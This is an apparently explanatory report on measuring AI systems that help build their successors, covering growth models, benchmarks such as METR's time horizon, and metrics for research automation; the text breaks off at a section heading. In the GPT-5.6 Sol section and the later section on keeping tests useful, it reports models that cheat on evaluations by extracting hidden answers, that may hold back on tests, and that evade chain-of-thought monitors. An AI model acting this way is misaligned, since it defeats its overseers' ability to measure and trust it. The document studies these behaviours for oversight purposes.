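# Measuring and overseeing AI systems that help build their successors: international standards and verification proposals

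## What it means for AI systems to help build their successors

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems, which are then better at developing the next ones. The mathematician I. J. Good gave an early version of the idea in 1965. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). By 2026 frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, were using their own models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. Some had also begun asking governments for common ways to measure this and for shared rules on when it should slow or stop.

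AI R&D automation is a broader term than recursive self-improvement (RSI) and covers the use of AI to do any amount of AI research and development. A laboratory can automate much of its research while people still direct all of it. Much of the public argument about RSI comes from people using the same name for this kind of automation and for RSI.

### How a laboratory makes a model

Research begins with proposals, such as a change to the training data or a guess about why a model misbehaves, and someone has to choose which ones get the company's computing power. AI systems now help make that choice. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, and in some cases outdid human experts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff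 and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own comparison of research decisions, its Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. But picking the better of two options is a much smaller job than deciding what a company should work on. The RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda.

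AI systems do the most in the next stage, experiments. Designing an experiment largely means writing and debugging code and assembling datasets. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff first copied short snippets from chatbots and later handed entire files to coding agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. The same article describes a longer project in which Anthropic gave agents an unsolved safety problem set by people, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers made modest progress in about a week, while the agents came close to solving it over 800 cumulative hours.

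The training run is the long computation that sets the model's internal parameters. Engineers watch for signs of failure and intervene while it runs, often by rule of thumb. Chan and colleagues found little data on how well AI systems help with that. AI systems contribute to this stage mostly beforehand, by writing code and generating training data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the final run took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute (the processing power that trains and runs models) in 2024, while experiments took the other 90%.

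The laboratory then evaluates the model to learn what it can do and how it behaves. AI systems draw charts, look for patterns across runs and help monitor other AI systems for misconduct. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says its people still assess the results and decide whether a system goes further, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

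AI systems help build their successors through internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. The new model assists with research on its successor, sometimes months before its public release and sometimes without ever being released. People decide what the model can access, and they have given it broad access. Sarma and colleagues note that such systems have insider-level access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence later systems.

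### Two meanings of one term, and a third

Everyone who speaks of recursive self-improvement (RSI) means some feedback from what models can do to how fast models improve. In a 2026 research note for METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill found no agreement beyond that. Some people, including Elon Musk, apply the term to any such feedback. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for fully autonomous improvement, without human direction, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

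The executives' statements of September 2026 are hard to follow without these definitions. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote for OpenAI that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement (RSI), with AI systems independently driving successive generations, "is not happening today". OpenAI's agents could do some research tasks that would take a skilled person several days, but he described this as evidence of where things were heading, not as RSI. Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen". These statements could both be true, because Lehane was denying that the process runs without people, while Amodei was saying that it has begun.

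On the loosest definition, AI systems have been helping to build their successors for years. In CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press report, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, calls this "weak recursion" and compares it with smiths using iron tools to make more iron. In "strong recursion", a technology plans and executes the development of its own successor, which the essay says has never happened in any field. The essay acknowledges that these labels can mislead, since weak recursion alone could raise AI capabilities faster over the coming year than ever before.

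The choice of definition determines what to measure. If any AI contribution counts, AI systems are already helping to build their successors, and what remains is to measure how much, as shares of code, tasks or researchers' time. If only full autonomy counts, those shares matter less than a record of who chose the research question, who judged the result and who approved the next training run. OpenAI's milestones differ in who makes such decisions. Its "research intern" carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, while the automated researcher it wants by March 2028 would, as Fortune (2026) describes it, set its own research questions. If acceleration is what counts, the relevant measure compares the actual pace of progress with the pace there would have been without AI, which has to be estimated because nobody can observe it.

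These quantities can change independently. A laboratory could have AI write all its code and move no faster because its researchers were still waiting for chips. Its pace could also double while people keep control, which is close to what METR found at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), with AI responsible for most of the speed-up and human researchers still in charge. A law that applied only to fully autonomous RSI would not have covered that speed-up, while one that applied to any AI contribution would have covered every frontier laboratory for years.

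### The feedback loop as a growth model

If AI took over all of the research, whether an intelligence explosion followed would depend, in the simplest model, on the size of two numbers. I. J. Good, however, thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Let A be the quality of a laboratory's software, meaning how little compute it needs to reach a given level of ability; A doubles when the same ability takes half the compute. Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in which the improvement per unit of time, Ȧ, depends on the amount of research labour L and on A itself:

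Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ measures the return to more research effort. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their joint output by only about 52%, as one would expect if some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, L^λ × A^(−β). With a fixed human staff, that rate falls as A rises, so the laboratory has to keep hiring to maintain it.

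Under full automation, the researchers are software running on chips. If better software lets the same chips do proportionately more research, L grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for L makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β) and divides the time needed for the next doubling by the same factor, so doublings get faster if λ is greater than β and slower if it is less.

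With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, the exponent is 0.1, and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. If the first takes twelve months, the second takes a little over eleven, and the eleventh takes six. The doubling times add up to a finite total, about fifteen years here, at which point A becomes infinite in the equation. No real laboratory would get there, but this is what economists mean by an intelligence explosion in the strict sense.

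If β rises to 0.75 and λ stays the same, the exponent is −0.15 and each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last. Software still improves without any human researchers, but the eleventh doubling takes nearly three years. Even with full automation, progress accelerates only if λ exceeds β, and a modest change in how quickly ideas get harder to find is enough to reverse the result.

### What the model leaves out

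The most serious omission is compute. In the model, doubling the number of automated researchers doubles research effort, although they must all share the same chips to test their ideas. If labour supplies one third of research effort and experimental compute the rest, then with a fixed stock of chips the effective λ in the first case drops from 0.6 to 0.2 and the exponent from 0.1 to −0.3. Progress then slows instead of accelerating, with each doubling taking 23% longer than the last. The one-third share is not unreasonable, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. The calculation also assumes that researchers and chips can substitute for each other fairly smoothly, and the one attempt to estimate this that Cunningham and colleagues discuss was inconclusive. If they are poor substitutes, the loop stalls sooner.

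Over longer periods, compute also speeds up AI progress, because developers use revenue from better models to buy more chips. The simple model leaves out this feedback loop too.

It also treats software as a single thing that AI improves evenly. If training has two steps that use equal resources and AI can optimise only one, total efficiency can at most double, even if that step comes to need no resources at all. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", with fast progress where results are easy to check and stalls at whatever AI cannot yet improve. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, start from the observation that AI agents have so far picked the low-hanging fruit, and compare an agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, likewise argues that self-improvement is real but won't lead to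 a fast takeoff. However, METR did not see evidence at Anthropic of significant bottlenecks to further progress, which weighs against expecting one to slow progress soon.

### How strong the loop is now

In their estimates, Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" instead of RSI. Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up even if the human workforce, the chips and every other outside input stopped growing. Their test is whether the product of three quantities exceeds one.

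The first is the return to research, λ divided by β in the notation above. They estimate it by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. Both had been roughly tripling each year, so the ratio is 1, which is the boundary between the two worked cases. The second is how strongly capabilities respond to better software. They put this at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The third is how much more research gets done when the models improve, and they had almost no direct evidence for it.

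They worked backwards to find the minimum value of the third term. With the other two terms at 1 and 6.5, it must exceed about 0.15, which means that one extra point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so that upgrade alone would have had to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the actual figure by comparing two dates. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not shown conclusively that AI sped up engineers at all. Sixteen index points later, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over sixteen points is about 9% per point, compounded. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger.

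The 9% figure is probably too high as an average, because people overrate their own gains and engineers' labour is only one input to research. It may be too low for the present, because the latest points on the index are likely worth more than the early ones. Reaching the threshold over those same sixteen points would have required roughly a tenfold gain. In METR's informal polls that autumn, Anthropic employees using the best internal model estimated their own gain at about twelvefold. That estimate can't be used in the calculation without the model's score on the index, but it makes the margin look smaller than it did in September.

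METR's finding of a doubled pace doesn't settle whether the test was met, because the test holds outside inputs fixed and Anthropic's inputs were growing. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but *Iron Makes Iron* objects that the compute for running models, which AI research assistants depend on, had grown enormously over the same period.

### Measurement, standards, oversight and verification

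A figure like 9% per point is a measurement, an estimate of some quantity with no consequences attached. A technical standard is an agreed method or specification, such as a common rule for what counts as an AI-led research task, so that two companies' percentages mean the same thing. It becomes binding only when a law or contract adopts it. Mint reports that OpenAI has called for international standards of this kind.

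Chan and colleagues say that people oversee a research process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it. The "oversight gap" is their term for how far the oversight a process gets falls short of what it needs. A company could use an agreed method to publish excellent automation figures while its staff understood less of the work each month.

Verification means that an outside party checks whether someone has kept a commitment, using evidence that the party being checked cannot easily falsify. Despite METR's access, its study of Anthropic was measurement rather than verification, because Anthropic supplied the internal data, held redaction rights, and had no commitment being tested. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most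 informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by saying that the details could show other developers how to go faster, and accepted that outsiders would find METR's work harder to check.

Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already test advanced AI models. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI's proposal would have CAISI evaluate the most capable models and recommend precautions, but would not give it the power to approve or block a release.

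## Testing how well AI systems can do AI research

Most of the evidence on whether AI systems can do AI research comes from benchmarks, tests whose designers fix a goal in advance along with a way to check whether a model has reached it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR relied on scores from such "well-specified tests" when it estimated that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed. A model that scores well on benchmarks may still contribute little to a laboratory's daily work.

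### Building a test

A benchmark needs a task, a way of scoring it, a record of how people did on the same task, and a scaffold, which is the software around the model. A language model only produces text, so the scaffold runs the commands the model writes, gives it the results, and repeats this until the model finishes or uses up its budget.

METR's RE-Bench consists of research engineering problems, such as making training code run faster. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR designed the problems so that most human experts could make progress in eight hours. Testers can therefore compare a model with a person who spent a working day on the same problem. MLE-bench reuses past machine-learning competitions. OpenAI ran a revised version on its GPT-6.2 Astra model. According to the company's description, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2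 Astra and Sol*, the model trains and refines another model on competition data, and OpenAI scores the predictions on held-out examples and ranks them against reference solutions. In PaperBench, also from OpenAI, an agent must rebuild the experiments of a published AI paper from scratch, and a grader marks the attempt against a detailed rubric.

A good RE-Bench score shows that a model can improve a metric someone else chose. MLE-bench is narrower, because competition organisers have already collected the data and set the target. PaperBench comes closest to testing a whole research project, but it starts from an idea that worked. Chan and colleagues similarly criticise current benchmarks for mainly testing software engineering rather than the ability to generate and rank research ideas.

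### Two tests of training speed

Anthropic gives its models code that trains a small language model and asks them to make the code run faster. It reports a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026, a large gain in one skill over eleven months. The size of the speed-up also depends on how inefficient the starting code was, because a program can run 52 times faster only if it was at least 52 times slower than necessary.

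METR ran a similar test from a much harder starting point. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models the volunteers' code from March 2026, which already included most of the easy gains, and let each run cost up to $10,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

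METR converts these results into an "expenditure horizon", the budget below which an agent produces more improvement than a person for the same money, and above which it produces less. It estimated that people needed roughly 16 hours for each 1% gain, or about $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR considers the human figure very uncertain, partly because it comes from interviews with only two of the contributors and an AI model's estimate. Those contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

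The underwhelming scores may already be out of date. thezvi calls GPT-6.2 Astra's result on OpenAI's NanoGPT test "a huge jump" and takes it as a sign that a model can quickly go from not that helpful to very helpful on a task.

### METR's time horizon

A percentage speed-up and a competition ranking can't be compared directly, so METR measures the difficulty of every task by how long it takes people to complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the method, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

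METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks under much the same conditions as the models. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its quality checks. As METR describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it then runs the model six independent times on each task and searches for runs in which the model exploited a loophole, with human reviewers making the final decision.

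METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/k). If k is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of twelve hours has an 80% horizon of only three.

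A twelve-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people twelve hours, not to how long a model can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so it isn't 50% on every twelve-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would need less time.

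According to the 2025 paper, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. The doubling time has since fallen to about four months. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about twelve hours. In May, it estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

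METR published a new version in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

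### Whether human hours measure difficulty

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not always add the same amount of difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the early growth in time horizons therefore required little improvement in the models. Growth since models passed 30 minutes is a better measure of improvement, because beyond that point difficulty does rise in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of human time.

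In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are contrived and that the sample of human testers is small and biased. METR concedes much of the first point, acknowledging that software scores every task, that none involves working with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes.

Using data from inside the laboratories, Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. METR times newcomers, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster, which explains part of the gap but not all of it.

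The gap also looks widest at the 80% level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the success rate of the company's agents in October at 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so the real-world horizon at a 50% success rate is closer to hours than to minutes at OpenAI. Success on real work seems to fall more gradually with task length than on METR's tasks, probably because a short task in a real laboratory can fail for reasons unrelated to its length, such as an ambiguous request. Anyone comparing a benchmark with real work should use the same success rate for both, and preferably make the comparison at more than one rate.

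### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

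The time horizon then depended on what METR did with those runs. METR published all three results:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Each treatment involves a guess about what the model would have done if it had worked honestly. Counting the runs as failures assumes that it couldn't have solved those tasks, and counting them as successes assumes that it could. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

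The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or between four and five doublings. At four months per doubling, the choice of scoring method makes as much difference as a year and a half of AI progress.

If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a 50% time horizon above 20 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's standard method but well over the limit under either of the others. Writing the standard method into the law would settle which result counts, but cheating lowers a model's score under that method. Of two equally able models, the one that cheated more would look less capable and might escape the safeguards. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the law would have to specify that wording too.

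METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

An uncertain measurement can be enough when a model's capabilities are well below a dangerous level. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025, METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. Every value in that range supported the same decision. For GPT-5.6 Sol, even the standard method's interval extends both below and above a 20-hour limit. A workable rule would need to specify who decides in such cases and what other evidence counts.

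### Research without an answer key

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried to test the part of research that benchmarks leave out. They gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute, and the papers' authors graded the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

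The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all of the engineering without human help. But they made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. A further run using GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

The agents could write and run everything they needed, so poor coding can't explain the failure. That makes the study more informative about research ability than another high score on a coding test. But it covers only two papers, and the graders had already answered the question in their own way, which might make them harder on a different approach. The agents were also given their question, so even a success wouldn't have shown whether they could choose one themselves.

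METR's November update included a task closer to that choice, in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them. According to Newsroom America, the staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had already used a set of conceptual arguments, alongside a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

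This weakness fits the way developers train their models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the three measures on which progress had sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Benchmark designers prefer checkable tasks for the same reason. Scores can therefore rise quickly on the work developers have trained for, while models' choice of research questions improves more slowly and is barely measured.

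### Keeping tests useful

A benchmark is saturated when models solve so much of it that it no longer distinguishes between them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and the interval around its twelve-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

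METR's remedy is to build much longer tasks (*February 2026 progress report*, 2026). In January, METR (2026) had already expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Timing people on tasks this long is expensive. At $150 an hour, one person's attempt at a task of four working weeks would cost $24,000, and that person might fail. A graded measure such as the expenditure horizon helps because it has no fixed top score, so a better model can score higher by making the training code even faster.

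Contamination, where a model has seen the answers during training, is a particular risk for tests built from public competitions and published papers. METR keeps some of its tasks private and, when it tests open models, uses only hosting companies that retain no data. Shadow evaluations offer stronger protection because the answers haven't been published. But evaluators can use each paper only until it is published, so they need a supply of researchers who are willing to share unfinished work and then grade the results.

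Scores also depend on the scaffold and on the limit on how much text the model may produce. METR tests scaffolds on a small, separate set of tasks before the main run, then checks whether that limit was high enough. This makes a poor setup less likely to hide a model's ability, but it also means that METR may test two models with different scaffolds. A rule that compares developers would need to specify whether every model gets the same scaffold or the one that suits it best.

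Models that recognise a test are harder to evaluate because they could behave unusually well or hold back their abilities. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and thezvi reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra held back on some biology tests, though the evidence is indirect.

One remedy is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI gave METR this text for GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR praised the company for not training against it, because such training might teach a model to hide its intentions. In some of OpenAI's tests, however, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. METR worries that later models may appear better behaved only because they have learned to avoid detection. It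 says that a traditional test before release cannot rule this out, and that doing so would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

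## Counting how much of a laboratory's research AI does

Measuring how much of a laboratory's daily research is done by AI requires information about the laboratory's own staff, computers and spending, not just benchmark results. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics in four groups. Companies would obtain the experimental metrics by testing AI systems, the survey metrics by questioning staff, the operational metrics by monitoring work in progress, and the organisational metrics largely from records they already keep.

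| Group | Metric | What it is meant to reveal | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Scores on tests of AI research skills | Whether AI could do the work | Low |
| Experimental | Results of people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether people still add anything | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Staged sabotage by an AI system told to subvert research | How often oversight systems would catch it | Low to moderate |
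| Experimental | Tests for misbehaviour such as cheating or deception | How much oversight the systems need | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | How fast AI is progressing | Low to moderate |
| Survey | Staff views on AI use and productivity | Where AI helps, and whether safety teams gain as much as others | Low |
| Survey | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | How far AI shapes choices such as launching a training run | High |
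| Operational | Researchers' use of time | How people's work is changing, and how much of it is oversight | Low to moderate |
| Operational | Defects in AI-generated work | What human and automated reviewers miss | Moderate to high |
| Operational | Attempts by AI systems to subvert real research | Whether the need for oversight is growing | Moderate to high |
| Organisational | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether fewer people do the work, and how many remain to oversee it | Moderate to high |
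| Organisational | Distribution of compute | Whether more of it goes to AI systems working inside the company | High |
| Organisational | Compute's share of research spending | Whether spending is moving from people to machines | Moderate |
| Organisational | Permission lists | What AI systems may do without human approval | Moderate to high |

The last column shows how sensitive Chan and colleagues consider the information. They expect companies to publish good test scores voluntarily, to attract customers and recruits, but warn that companies may leave out weak ones. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps releasing only industry-wide totals, for four of the metrics: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, attempts at subversion, the distribution of compute, and compute's share of spending. Both metrics rated "high" are among these four, so a purely voluntary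 system would probably leave the public with test scores and staff surveys, which reveal much less about who is doing the research.

Several of the metrics are more informative together. A permission list records what AI systems are formally allowed to do, while the survey of high-stakes decisions would record what they actually did, such as drawing up the options or making a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. A company could add the survey questions to the form that managers sign before a training run. If AI was influencing more decisions while reviewers were finding more defects in its work, the company would have good reason to worry, even if neither trend was alarming alone.

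The number of researchers is harder to interpret. It could hold steady or even rise as automation advances, because people become more valuable while some of the work still depends on them. It might therefore fall only very late. Most of the other metrics also record automation that has already happened, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there may be little time to respond once a trend looks worrying.

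### Time, compute and spending

A company would measure researchers' time with software that recognises what is on their screens and sorts it into categories. Some categories are traditional research activities, such as writing code, designing experiments and reading papers. Others exist only because of AI, such as instructing a coding agent or reviewing its output. The company would report the mean and median share of time that researchers spend on each. A steady shift from writing code to reviewing it would be strong evidence of automation, and the hours spent reviewing would also show how much oversight people are providing.

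Screen time is an incomplete measure of research effort, because a researcher may spend half as long on a task but concentrate twice as hard, or have their best idea on the way home. New company priorities can also move time between categories without any change in automation. Staff may object to the tracking software, so a company would have to settle the privacy questions before using it.

Compute records show what a company uses its machines for. Chan and colleagues would divide the company's compute between training, experiments, evaluation, serving customers and "internal inference", which means running models for the company's own research. If internal inference doubles while customer use stays level, AI is probably doing more of the research, whereas if both double, the company has probably just grown. But a more efficient model needs less compute for the same work, so internal inference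 could fall even while AI did more of the research.

Anthropic has also published estimates of how much of its research compute goes to safety work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the share was about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute in a sample week in July 2026, and about 12% of the compute used for AI-driven R&D. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company considers these estimates conservative and that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. The figures help to show whether safety research is benefiting from automation, but they don't measure how much of the research AI does.

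The capital share is the simplest of the fourteen to calculate:

capital share = compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100

If AI takes over work that people used to do, spending should move from salaries to compute and the capital share should rise, but it can also rise for other reasons. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on researchers and $2 billion on compute, a capital share of 67%. If it then spends another $2 billion on a larger training run, the share rises to 80%, although AI is doing no more of the research than before. The distribution of compute would help distinguish the two cases by showing whether the extra money went to training or to internal inference. An advantage of the capital share is that companies already track R&D spending for tax purposes, under standard definitions.

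### Epoch AI's six levels of automation

A company could collect all of these figures and still not know which research tasks AI does. Economists who study automation in other industries usually start from O\*NET, a database that breaks down about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. The entry closest to AI researcher includes tasks as vague as analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software".

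Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, proposes a more detailed list for AI research, with over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The "Run" category covers monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping models available to users. Denain, Kwon and Ho split a task when two parts of it seemed likely to be automated at very different times. They also divided work that requires "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, into finer tasks because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do it.

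They then rated each task for how much of it current AI systems automate:

- **Level 0, not used:** AI adds nothing.
- **Level 1, marginal:** AI is occasionally convenient for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text, but doesn't change how people do the work.
- **Level 2, assists:** AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything.
- **Level 3, collaborates:** AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together.
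- **Level 4, leads:** AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.
- **Level 5, autonomous:** AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

Denain, Kwon and Ho call the ratings "quite subjective" and invite corrections. They published the ratings in a series of informal essays which, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), represent their authors' views and not necessarily Epoch AI's. They also recognise that some human tasks may disappear instead of being automated. For example, AI systems might not need to write memos for each other. If AI systems made progress in ways that look nothing like human research, a list of human tasks would miss it.

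### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Three months later, Anthropic used these levels for a prototype index of its own research. Mint reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, meaning that this share had reached level 4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and Claude had not reached level 5 in any area that Anthropic measured. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company released the figure alongside three measurements meant to show the pace of AI development.

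The rise since February is less abrupt than it looks, because a modest improvement in the model can move many tasks up a level if they were just below the boundary. If a quarter of the work moved from level 3 to level 4, the average level would rise by only 0.25 on a scale of five. The 26% also depends heavily on how graders distinguish "close human direction" from "a high-level ask", since most of the remaining work is only one level lower.

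Anthropic took its evidence from internal work records, including Slack messages, which could overstate or understate AI's share of the research. Agents leave a much longer written trace than a researcher thinking through a problem, and in August about 30,000 of them were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. The records could also miss routine work that agents finish without trouble, because people may not discuss it.

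Any such percentage also depends on how much weight each task gets. Suppose a team completes 90 small fixes that would each take a person one hour and a redesign that would take 210 hours, and AI leads all of the fixes but not the redesign. AI has led 99% of the work if every task counts equally, but 30% if tasks are weighted by human working time.

Anthropic's own models then graded the work. Business Today reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there are no standard methods. A model might overrate its own contribution or repeat the optimism of the people whose messages it reads. A high grade also does not guarantee that anyone understood the work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that a person can supervise and approve a task at level 4 without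 understanding it.

### OpenAI's research intern

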